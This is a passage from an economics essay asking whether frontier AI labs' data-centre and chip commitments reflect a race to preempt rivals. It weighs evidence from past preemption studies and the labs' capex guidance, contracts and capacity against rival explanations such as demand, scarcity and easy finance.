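Open models have stayed a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months since January 2026, and its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

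Forecasts that open models would soon catch up have been inaccurate. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

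A model a few months behind the leaders can still take business from them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

The evidence suggests that followers mostly stay a few months behind an advancing frontier, without fully catching up or falling further behind. In the OpenRouter data, a lab's distance from the leading group was on average about the same six months later, even though the boost from any single release faded. AI may already be speeding up research at all the leading labs without changing the gaps between them. If a lab kept a growing lead to itself, benchmarks of released models wouldn't show it.

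For a lab near the frontier, a delay of a few months is expensive, and a lead of a few months pays well but only briefly. This gives labs a good reason to race to release models, but a much weaker reason to order a data centre years before it would otherwise be worth having. The exception is when chips or power are so scarce that a lab that ordered later couldn't train a competitive model at all.

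## How have economists detected preemption in other industries?

Preemption is hard to detect because a firm that invests early to beat a rival looks much like one that invests early because it expects high profits. In the earlier timing example, a firm expected to earn 10 a year while it had the market to itself, and the threat of preemption made it invest after 2.7 years instead of 5.5. A firm that expected 17.6 a year and had no rival to fear would also have invested after 2.7 years, so an outsider who saw only the investment date couldn't tell the two apart.

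Preemption is hard to detect because the same data fit more than one explanation, which economists call an identification problem. When two rivals invest early at the same time, each may be trying to get ahead of the other, or both may have heard the same good news about demand. In the simplest preemption models, one firm leads and the other waits for years, so firms that expand together fit the shared-news explanation at least as well as preemption.

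Successful preemption also leaves little evidence, because a rival kept out by an early investment never appears in the data. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* that such a market is hard to distinguish from one that no other firm threatened to enter.

Differences between markets can hide the effect of rivals even when rivals do enter. Igami and Yang (2016), in *Unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic games*, followed five hamburger chains in 400 neighbourhood markets in Canadian cities from 1970 to 2005. Once they allowed for lasting differences between neighbourhoods, the presence of rivals clearly made a chain less likely to open a new shop. Without that adjustment, a chain seemed no less likely to open a shop where its rivals already had some, even after allowing for population and income, because good locations attract all the chains.

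Sometimes a firm's motive is fairly clear. In the early 1970s, DuPont had 40 per cent of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and began building a plant twice the normal size to forestall expansion by its rivals. But the motive doesn't show how much smaller or later the plant would otherwise have been. Economists can't remove rivals' ability to react while holding demand and costs fixed, so they compare markets where preemption would work with markets where it wouldn't, or use a model to calculate what firms would have done without the threat from rivals.

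### Markets of different sizes

Ellison and Ellison (2011) proposed a test based on market size. Suppose entering a market costs 100 this year and 60 next year, and no firm earns anything until next year.

| Market | Worth to a single firm | Worth to each of two firms | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 20 | Nobody enters |
| Medium | 120 | 50 | A firm that enters now gains 20 and keeps its rival out |
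| Large | 200 | 80 | Both firms wait and enter next year |

A firm gains nothing by hurrying into a large market, because its rival will enter anyway. A medium-sized market has room for only one firm, so each has a reason to enter first. If firms are racing, early entry should therefore be most common in medium-sized markets. If they are only responding to expected profits, early entry should become more common as market size increases.

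Ellison and Ellison applied this idea to American drugs that lost their patents between 1986 and 1992. Advertising a drug to doctors can also help the makers of generic copies, so a company may deter them by advertising less. If potential rivals couldn't see this spending before deciding whether to enter, companies would have no deterrence motive, and spending should rise or fall steadily with market size. Companies in medium-sized markets instead advertised less than those in smaller or larger markets as their patents neared expiry. But fewer results were statistically significant when Ellison and Ellison also compared companies' behaviour with their own in earlier years, and they called the evidence "not very strong". The test can detect deterrence without showing how much it changed spending.

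Gil and colleagues used the same idea to study the timing of entry. Between 1945 and 1957, drive-in cinemas spread across the United States while the cost of opening one fell and more films became available, so owners had a good reason to delay opening. Customers sat in cars that often had poor heating, so a cinema could open on more days in a warm county. Gil and colleagues measured market size by the share of days with a high between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius, because this share affects a cinema's revenue but not the price of land or screens.

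Among the 1,996 counties that got a drive-in during the period, the chance of having one before 1950 rose with the share of warm days until that share reached about 47 per cent, and then fell. The number of drive-ins a county had by the end of the period showed no such decline, which counts against the explanation that the hottest counties were just worse markets. The evidence for the decline in early entry is fairly thin. The average county had only 34 per cent warm days, and when Gil and colleagues divided the counties into fifths, only the warmest fifth showed a drop.

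### Markets that grow at different speeds

A firm that fears no rival has no reason to enter a market before current profits there cover the cost of operating. Igami and Yang found that hamburger chains were more likely to open shops in neighbourhoods where the population was about to grow faster. They took this as a hint of racing, although they couldn't rule out that growing neighbourhoods were attractive for some other reason.

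In *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024) used the effect of market growth to test for preemption. Suppose entry costs 100 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A market of size m yields m a year to a single firm, or 0.4m to each of two. If firms fix their entry dates in advance, the first enters when the market reaches size 10, however fast the market is growing, because its annual profit then covers the interest on its entry cost.

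If the firms can preempt each other, the first enters at a market size of only 8.1 when the market grows by 2 per cent a year, and at 6.25 when it grows by 5 per cent. In both cases, it accepts early losses in return for a period of high profits before its rival enters. Faster growth brings those profits sooner, so the firm is willing to enter a smaller market.

Bollinger and colleagues studied the first petrol station, restaurant and hotel to open in isolated markets around American highway exits, using traffic to measure market size. After allowing for location, petrol stations and three-star hotels fitted the prediction for firms that race. Restaurants and hotels as a whole did not. Bollinger and colleagues suggest this is because restaurants and hotels can differ from their neighbours in more than location. A budget motel takes few guests from a luxury hotel, so it gains less by opening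 first.

This test needs fewer assumptions than a full model of the industry, but it can't show how much earlier the petrol stations opened because of the race.

### What would firms have done without the threat?

To measure the effect, Igami and Yang first estimated how often each chain opened or closed shops in different circumstances. They next worked out what profits and costs would make those decisions sensible. They then calculated what McDonald's would have done if its rivals had opened and closed shops without regard to how many shops it had. The rivals would still have competed for its customers and been as numerous on average, but McDonald's could no longer have discouraged them by opening shops first.

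In this scenario, McDonald's doesn't reach an average of one shop for every four markets until 1992, more than ten years later than in the estimated model. This effect is very large but not implausible for this industry, because the chains' planners said that three shops were enough to fill a typical neighbourhood, so each early opening left noticeably less room for rivals.

But the estimate depends heavily on what "without the threat" means. When Igami and Yang removed the rivals altogether, McDonald's expanded faster than in their preferred scenario, because it had more customers to itself. They also made every chain fix its opening dates in advance, as in Reinganum's model. The chains then opened many shops in the first few years and almost none afterwards, because each still wanted its planned dates to come before its rivals'. Compared with that scenario, the ability to react would seem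 to have slowed the chains down.

Gil and colleagues used a benchmark in which each potential entrant commits at the start to a probability of entering in each period, and can't change it after seeing what others have done. The published version of *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* estimates that preemption increased the number of early entrants by up to 40 per cent in medium-sized markets. The 2024 version put the increase at up to 50 per cent. Preemption also raised entry costs by 5 per cent and reduced firms' expected value by 1 per cent.

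These losses are small compared with those in the earlier timing example, where preemption cut the two firms' average value by about a quarter. One reason is that drive-in owners who entered early gained some of what the others lost. The race also barely changed how many drive-ins a county ended up with, so it mainly led owners to buy equipment before it became cheaper.

The model fits the earliest years badly, so the size of the estimated effect on early entry is less certain than its direction. The model predicts 0.085 drive-ins per county by the end of 1947, when there were actually 0.015. By the end of 1949 the gap is proportionally smaller, with 0.27 predicted and 0.19 actual.

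### Where preemption mattered little

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, studied when American hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging scanners. He used differences in demand and competition between local markets to estimate the profits and costs of adopting, and then separated two effects of competition. The first is business stealing, in which a hospital's scanner attracts patients who would have gone elsewhere. It affects when a hospital wants to buy even if all the hospitals have fixed their dates in advance. The second is preemption, the further change in timing when hospitals can react to one another.

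Competition substantially changed when hospitals bought scanners and how much they gained from them, mostly because hospitals took business from each other. A market can therefore be highly competitive without much of a race to be first. Evidence that AI labs take customers from each other would not, by itself, show that they order data centres early to preempt each other.

A firm may also have a strong motive to preempt and still move late. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had much to gain by preempting newcomers and could innovate at lower cost, but they innovated later than newcomers did. At least 51 per cent of this gap in timing arose because new drives would take sales from the established firms' old ones. Slow investment by a firm with a large existing business therefore doesn't prove that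 it is unconcerned about rivals.

The clearest negative result comes from *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987), which examined investment in 38 chemical products and found that established producers rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. They generally invested much as new entrants did. Entrants have no established position to defend, so their investment roughly shows what the established firms would have done without a motive to deter entry.

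This is good evidence against the use of idle plants as a threat, but weaker evidence against preemption in general. Dixit argued that a plant deters a rival only if its owner would run it after the rival arrived, and a plant that is running doesn't count as excess capacity.

Lieberman's companion study of 39 chemical products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), found that in industries with few producers, established firms invested more after a newcomer entered but cut back when another established firm expanded. A firm that builds early to discourage a rival hopes for the second response. If AI labs behaved in the same way, an early order would be more likely to discourage an established competitor than to drive out a newcomer. But a firm may cut back because its rival has already met the extra demand, so the cutback doesn't show that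 the rival expanded in order to cause it.

### Signs to look for in AI

These methods are difficult to apply to frontier AI. Gil and colleagues could compare thousands of counties, while a few AI labs compete in what is largely a single world market. Four signs would still make preemption more likely, especially if they appeared together:

- The first mover builds ahead of its own demand. A lab would order more capacity, or order it sooner, than its expected customers and research could justify if it had no rival. Current sales are a poor guide to this, because even a lab with no competitors would have to order early if data centres took years to build.
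- The follower delays or shrinks its plans in response. The change should come after the follower learns of the first mover's order, and without bad news about demand that would have affected both labs. A shortage of chips could also make a follower cut its plans, whatever the first mover intended.
- The returns to leading fall to those of following. After paying the extra cost of ordering early, the first mover would earn no more than a similar lab that waited. Equal returns are weak evidence on their own, since they would also occur if going first had never been an advantage. Unequal returns don't rule out a race either, because a lab with lower costs can win one and keep most of the benefit.
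- Labs hurry less where no rival is near. A lab might order later when its closest competitor falls behind or can't get financing, even though its own prospects haven't changed. This is the most informative sign, because good news about demand would give a lab a reason to invest early whether or not it had a close rival.

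## What does the labs' capital spending show?

All four signs depend on knowing who committed to what, and when. The best-dated record comes from the hyperscalers, which report their capital spending (capex) every quarter. This is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so their spending covers most of what the labs rent or use.

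In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled the 2023 to 2025 figures in the table below from annual reports. The 2026 figures are each company's latest guidance (its own public forecast), as collected by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, except for Oracle's, which is the forecast that Wachter and Wachter reported in June. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

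| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance | 2027, in the company's words | 2027, outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | "Increase significantly" | 255 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | "Meaningfully more" | 285 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | Growth in the year to June 2027 | 250 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | Further increases | 195 |
| Oracle | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | No figure | 105 |
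| Total | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | | 1,090 |

None of the five has published a number for 2027. The last column holds Wachter and Wachter's estimates, based on signed contracts, leases and revenue plans. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, mentions an expected $300 billion for Alphabet in 2027, but the company's finance chief put off details until the next quarterly results.

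The rows are only roughly comparable. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June and Oracle's for years ending in May, while Microsoft's 2026 figure is for the calendar year. Amazon's figures include warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026. The table also omits xAI and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

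Capital spending can also change without any change in what a company builds. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. Under accounting rules, many of its future leases will therefore no longer count as capital spending, so Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 to about $175 billion without changing its actual plans. Higher component prices, by contrast, raised Microsoft's spending in the quarter to June, so part of the industry's growth in spending bought no extra capacity.

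### Did anyone back down?

If early investment deters rivals, a follower should cut or delay its planned spending after a first mover raises its own. Fitzgerald's record of spending guidance for 2026 allows a simple test of this.

| | January | July | October | Change in midpoint since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | +10% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | +11% |
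| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | +12% |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (an estimate) | 175 | 170 | Not comparable |

Alphabet raised its guidance twice, to $180–190 billion in the spring and to $195–205 billion on 22 July. A week later, Microsoft said its plans for the year were unchanged apart from the treatment of leases. Amazon's guidance rose by $20 billion between January and July, and Meta raised the bottom of its range, so none of the four companies scaled back its plans.

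Microsoft made the only cut, lowering its forecast by $5 billion in late October because, it said, other companies had delivered capacity late. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion a week earlier, on October 21, but a firm of Microsoft's size is unlikely to revise a year's building plans in a week. The timing is therefore weak evidence that a follower gave way to a first mover. More apparent retreats may follow. Alphabet spent $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and must spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth to reach its guidance, so a few late shipments would leave it short.

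Microsoft had also changed course a year earlier, by spending more. In mid-2025 it expected its capacity shortage to ease, but by October it had spent $34.9 billion in a quarter for which it had predicted $30 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Directions on Microsoft (2025), which reported the remark, connects it to a shortage of supply, so Hood may have meant that Microsoft was behind on its customers' orders rather than behind Amazon or Google.

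Rising guidance can rule out a large deterrent effect but not a small one, because a follower can raise its spending and still build less than it would have otherwise. In the earlier capacity example with the lower volatility, deterrence made the follower build 0.256 units instead of 0.273, or 6 per cent less. It also made the follower wait until demand was about 6.5 per cent higher. If demand were growing by 70 per cent a year, that would delay the follower by about six weeks. Effects of this size could easily go unnoticed in forecasts that companies revise once a quarter and that rise by a tenth in nine months.

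### What the labs committed to, and when

The hyperscalers build only partly for the labs, so the labs' own contracts are a more direct test. The dates of the main commitments are approximate. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI, and its later events come from the contracts described earlier.

| Date | Lab | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Signs a cloud contract with Google |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI | Signs large contracts with Microsoft |
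| February 2026 | OpenAI | Signs with Amazon |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Expands its contracts with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts and adds CoreWeave |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic and xAI | Anthropic agrees to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | Sets a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year, starting "as early as 2028" |
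| November 2026 | OpenAI | Leases 457 megawatts from TensorWave for six years |

Unlike the rest, SpaceX's goal is not binding. The Amazon contracts are much firmer. According to Wachter and Wachter, OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and Anthropic to 5 gigawatts, with deliveries starting to increase in 2027.

OpenAI moved first in 2024 and 2025, at least in scale. It roughly tripled its data centre capacity each year, while Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both years. OpenAI also signed with Amazon two months before Anthropic's large expansion in April 2026, so if Anthropic was responding, it did so by ordering more capacity.

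OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 was a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and about 1.4 for Anthropic a year earlier. On those forecasts, Anthropic is growing faster and catching up, as the smaller firm does in Novy-Marx's model, where firms can keep building. A deterred follower would settle for a smaller size.

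xAI comes closest to a lab that gave way, because it handed a large cluster to a competitor. But it also planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100 chips, more than twice what it had in total at the end of 2025. A lab that had given up on the frontier would have little use for that, unless it meant to become a landlord.

### How much capacity does each lab have?

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI and Google DeepMind close together, with xAI well behind.

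| Lab | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | OpenAI's published figure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps a little under 2 million | Slightly less than half of Google's 4 million chips in operation |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and one known campus with 500,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps 1 million | About half of the 2.3 million that Meta owned |
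| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly Colossus 1 and 2 |

The rows for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use AI chips to rank posts and choose advertisements, and Google rents out about half of its AI computing through its cloud business. Meta has been shifting chips towards its frontier lab since late 2025. For Anthropic, part of the evidence is a memo from a competitor, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

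How the labs divide this capacity is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the method behind its AI Chip Users Explorer, which estimates the total computing that each of these five labs uses for research, development and inference. It treats use separately from ownership, which is essential for labs that rent computing. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports the median of many simulations in which the uncertain inputs vary, and a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. These totals do not show what share of a lab's computing goes to training.

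Anthropic's training share can be roughly estimated from its accounts. Its compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of revenue a year later. If we assume that serving customers cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue in both periods, everything else, including training, research and idle chips, fell from 80 per cent of its computing costs in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026.

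| Assumed cost of serving customers, per dollar of revenue | Remaining share, first half of 2025 | Remaining share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 85% | 45% |
| 40 cents | 80% | 27% |
| 50 cents | 75% | 9% |

The size of the remaining share depends heavily on the assumption, so we can't tell from these figures how much Anthropic trains. The fall in that share is more robust, because even if serving was less efficient in 2025 and cost 70 cents, the share that year was still 65 per cent. We would expect the same fall at any lab whose customers arrive after its chips do, whether or not it has a rival.

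It also makes comparisons between labs unreliable. On a given date, a lab may have the highest training share only because its sales have grown most slowly. The share also depends on which chips are counted. The figure for OpenAI's capacity excludes the chips that Microsoft and others use to run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, which might add 25 per cent. If OpenAI used half of its own capacity for training, counting those chips would lower its training share to 40 per cent.

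The evidence doesn't establish that labs which commit early have higher training shares, and two cases count against a simple link. xAI built early but rented out nearly half of its capacity instead of training on all of it. Alphabet gives frontier research first claim on its chips, ahead of Search, YouTube and its cloud customers, according to the summary of its July earnings call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Alphabet could have set that priority whether it had ordered its chips early or late.

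### Amodei's warning about bankruptcy

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that buying too much computing could bankrupt the company, even though he expected the whole industry's spending on infrastructure to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" (quoted in Wachter and Wachter). A lab can forecast the industry's spending correctly and still go bankrupt if its own revenue arrives after its bills are due.

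Suppose a lab sells $10 billion a year and expects to sell either $50 billion or $100 billion next year, with equal probability. It must order its computing now, and each dollar of computing lets it serve two dollars of sales. Its other costs are $10 billion.

| Computing ordered | Profit if demand is $100 billion | Profit if demand is $50 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $40 billion | −$10 billion | $15 billion |
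| $25 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |

The orders are equally good on average, but only the large one can leave the lab unable to pay, so a lab without a rich parent company would prefer the small one. But if the customers it has to turn away sign with a competitor, and this costs the lab another $10 billion in future profit, the small order is worth only $10 billion on average. The lab may then risk the large order.

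Amodei's explanation is therefore good evidence that Anthropic saw value in holding back and was not ordering all the computing it might use. It doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its rivals, because a lab in a preemption race also weighs the danger of ordering too soon, but accepts more of that danger than it would if it had no rivals.

Anthropic's next commitments fit a company that waits for demand and then buys. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter of 2026, and its large agreements with Amazon and Google followed in April. By October its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, about fourteen times the $65 billion in annualised revenue it had passed during the year. But OpenAI's contract with Amazon also came before Anthropic's April agreements, so the timing doesn't rule out a response to a rival.

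Anthropic seems to have handled the risk of bankruptcy partly through the conditional and cancellable contracts described earlier. A company afraid of overbuying should want such terms, even though they make its orders less likely to deter rivals.

Holding back on computing capacity proved expensive for Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's capacity, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025, and that this may include a large premium. A lab that expects to pay such a premium if it runs short has a reason to order early, even if its order doesn't affect anyone else's plans.

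### What SpaceX's leases say about commitment

xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models but was able to rent it out instead. Being able to rent out capacity changes how strongly building it commits a developer to training.

The earlier example of capacity as a threat shows by how much. There, the price was 90 minus total output, a unit of capacity cost 30, and the first mover gained by building 30 units because its rival then built only 15. The last of those 30 units adds 15 to the first mover's revenue. If the first mover could lease a unit to someone outside the market for more than 15, it would do so rather than run the unit itself, and its rival would anticipate this and build more.

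| What the first mover can get for a unit elsewhere | Most units it can credibly keep in use | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | 30 | 15 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 |
| 30 (the full cost) | 20 | 20 |

If the first mover can recover the full cost of its capacity by reselling it, it gains no advantage from going first. The capacity works as a threat only if reselling it would lose money, and here that loss must be at least half the purchase price for the first mover to keep its whole advantage.

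The example assumes that the tenant is in another market, but Anthropic competes directly with xAI. This case is worse for deterrence because the capacity that xAI built first ended up serving its rival's customers or training its rival's models. If the whole $15 billion a year were for Colossus 1, the rate would be about $5.70 per hour for each H100 equivalent. The actual rate is lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2, but xAI evidently had a profitable alternative to using all its capacity to compete.

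Alphabet has also used SpaceX's capacity. In the July call summarised by Statementdog, its managers described such outside capacity as a temporary bridge that let the company serve large customers. They accepted higher short-term costs because they expected a good return later. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and has still found it worthwhile to rent more, so an owner with spare chips should have little trouble renting them out.

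Chips are easy to lease out while they are scarce, but that may not last, and a glut would lower the rent. Scarcity makes an early order more damaging to a rival that can't find chips elsewhere, but it also gives the owner more reason to lease the chips out, perhaps to that same rival. In a glut, the owner has few alternatives to using the chips itself, but its rival can buy more chips cheaply.

SpaceX also keeps some ability to reverse the leases. Either side can cancel the Anthropic contract from early 2027, so xAI could take Colossus 1 back for its own training. A rival should therefore plan for the possibility that xAI will train on the cluster, without assuming that it will.

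### Did customers simply want more computing?

Demand is the simplest rival explanation, and the evidence for it is strong. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It more than doubled in the third. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 43 per cent in the quarter to June. Microsoft said that its customers wanted more than it could supply and that any capacity it opened early sold quickly. Amazon's managers think that its cloud business can grow by over 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

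A firm that builds mainly to deter a rival should have spare capacity for a while, but these companies are short of capacity. The shortage doesn't rule out preemption, since they might have ordered even less without rivals. It does mean they don't need a strategic motive to justify what they have built so far.

The labs are also the hyperscalers' customers, so preemption among the labs could appear in the hyperscalers' accounts as ordinary demand. Microsoft's contracted future revenue grew by 84 per cent in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25 per cent excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI ordered early because it feared Anthropic, Microsoft would still see an ordinary customer with a signed contract.

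Current sales depend much less on the labs. In the same year, customers other than frontier labs provided nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue. Demand from ordinary businesses therefore supports much of the building now under way, while the case for building in later years depends more on a few labs' ability to pay.

### Are they all equally optimistic?

Firms may also invest at the same time because they hold the same view of AI's future. Wachter and Wachter infer what firms would have to believe for their investment to be worthwhile. Their model assumes that firms buy capital until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover its cost, so a firm whose productivity doubles by the model's measure wants twice as much capital.

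In 2022, before the boom, the five companies in the first table spent $155 billion. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion. Let B be the factor by which managers think the productivity of AI has risen. The companies then want capital of 620B. In the model, they reach it in one year, starting from the 75 per cent of the old capital that has not worn out, and then replace a quarter of the new total in each of the next three years. This gives

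620B − 0.75 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × 620B = 2,452,

so B is about 2.7. In the model, a rise in productivity of this size increases output by 93 per cent while capital stays the same, and by the full factor of 2.7 only once the companies have also expanded their capital 2.7-fold.

Nearly half of the total is the estimate for 2027, which no company has confirmed. The larger problem here is that the calculation assumes there is no race, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. They cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) on winner-take-all research races, in which each firm invests as if it might win and the firms spend more in total than they would if they decided together. If a quarter of the spending came from such a race, the same formula would give a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.7.

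They also repeat the calculation for each company, assuming that company expects to be the only one to survive. The factor then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Part of the spread comes from the starting points, since Amazon was spending heavily on warehouses in 2022 and Oracle was small. But the spread may also mean Oracle expects to win business from the others, and five companies can't all increase their share of one market.

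Optimism and preemption can each produce the same $2,452 billion, so this method can't be used to distinguish them. Other evidence fits shared optimism fairly well. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their 2026 guidance by almost the same percentage, as they would if they were all reacting to the same news about demand or the same rise in component prices. Managers also know that optimism can prove mistaken. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the company's July call that everybody was reading a book about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

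### Are they securing scarce chips and power?

A company that expects a shortage should order early even if it does not care what its rivals do. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases not yet begun and similar obligations. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that these commitments stretch past 2031. Microsoft's late deliveries show that fear of a shortage is reasonable.

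This explanation overlaps with preemption. If Anthropic orders chips in 2026 only because OpenAI would otherwise take them, it is preempting OpenAI in the market for chips. It might instead order early because factories need two years' notice, which isn't preemption but would produce the same contract.

A company might buy chips to secure its own supply or to deprive rivals of them, and what it does with the chips helps distinguish the two motives. A firm trying to deprive its rivals would keep even the chips it couldn't use well itself. Hardly anyone seems to be doing this. Google sells computing to Anthropic and OpenAI and has begun to sell its own chips, Amazon also supplies both labs, and SpaceX rents computing to two competitors. Google serves its own frontier research first, so its rivals may get less than they would from a neutral supplier, but it still sells them a great deal.

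The shortage may become more of a reason to race. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI computing, probably 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples. Starting from 20 per cent, their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. Long before then, unless chip production sped up, neither could get many more chips without leaving fewer for the other. Each would then have a much stronger reason to order first.

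### Or is money too easy to raise?

Companies may build a lot because investors are eager to fund it. Alphabet's capital spending was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. It had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June. Oracle arranged $50 billion of financing in February for the construction it planned in its next financial year.

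Money has nevertheless become tighter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. The combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of these three and Microsoft fell to $62 billion over the previous twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 per cent after it published its results, although slow growth in its search business also worried investors. Three of the four companies still kept or raised their spending forecasts for 2026, which suggests that easy finance is not the main cause of the boom.

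Of these companies, Microsoft needs outside money least. It had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to June and expects free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. It has also expanded quickly, so easy finance is unlikely to be what drives it. Easy finance matters more for Oracle and the independent labs, which could not have made commitments on this scale from their own profits. Willing investors make a race possible for these companies but are not the reason for it.

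Flexible spending is also a poor deterrent. About two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes on chips and other short-lived equipment. When asked in July how Microsoft would cope with a glut, Hood said that "you just slow down" these purchases, and that the company could also postpone much of its building. That reassures shareholders, but a rival that heard it would learn that Microsoft's plans can change.

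### Which signs of preemption are there?

xAI is the clearest example of a lab building ahead of its own needs, since it had a large cluster to spare within months of expanding. The hyperscalers, by contrast, report a shortage of computing capacity. Competition with each other may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to order more than they otherwise would have, but outsiders can't tell without the labs' private demand forecasts.

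So far, followers have not retreated on any large scale. Anthropic expanded after OpenAI did, and no hyperscaler cut its guidance because a competitor had raised its own. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that early orders are keeping rivals small, but it is much weaker evidence against a race to be early, since firms can hurry to go first even if that never discourages a rival.

We can't yet tell whether leading is any more profitable than following, because most of the large contracts have years to run and OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's. The limited evidence doesn't suggest a large reward for committing first. OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, and by late 2026 their models were equally capable.

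The spending data also cannot show whether labs hurry less when no rival is near, because the gap between labs did not vary enough. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while Anthropic's cloud bill stayed at the same fraction of OpenAI's, and demand soared in both years. A better test would be a period when one leading lab lost its financing while customers kept buying from the others.

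Demand and scarcity can explain most of the labs' spending up to 2026 without preemption. The best evidence for preemption is the labs' long contracts for chips and power they will need in 2027 and later, because demand in those years is uncertain and one lab's order can leave less for the other. But a lab that expected a shortage would sign many of the same contracts even if it weren't trying to preempt its rival.

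## Does the race make the industry invest too much?

Labs may invest more or less in total than is best for society. The benchmark in this section is the socially efficient amount, which maximizes everyone's gains minus everyone's costs. Payments from one party to another cancel out in this sum. If a lab takes a contract from a rival whose model is just as good, the lab's gain is the rival's loss and society is no better off. This business stealing encourages labs to invest too much.

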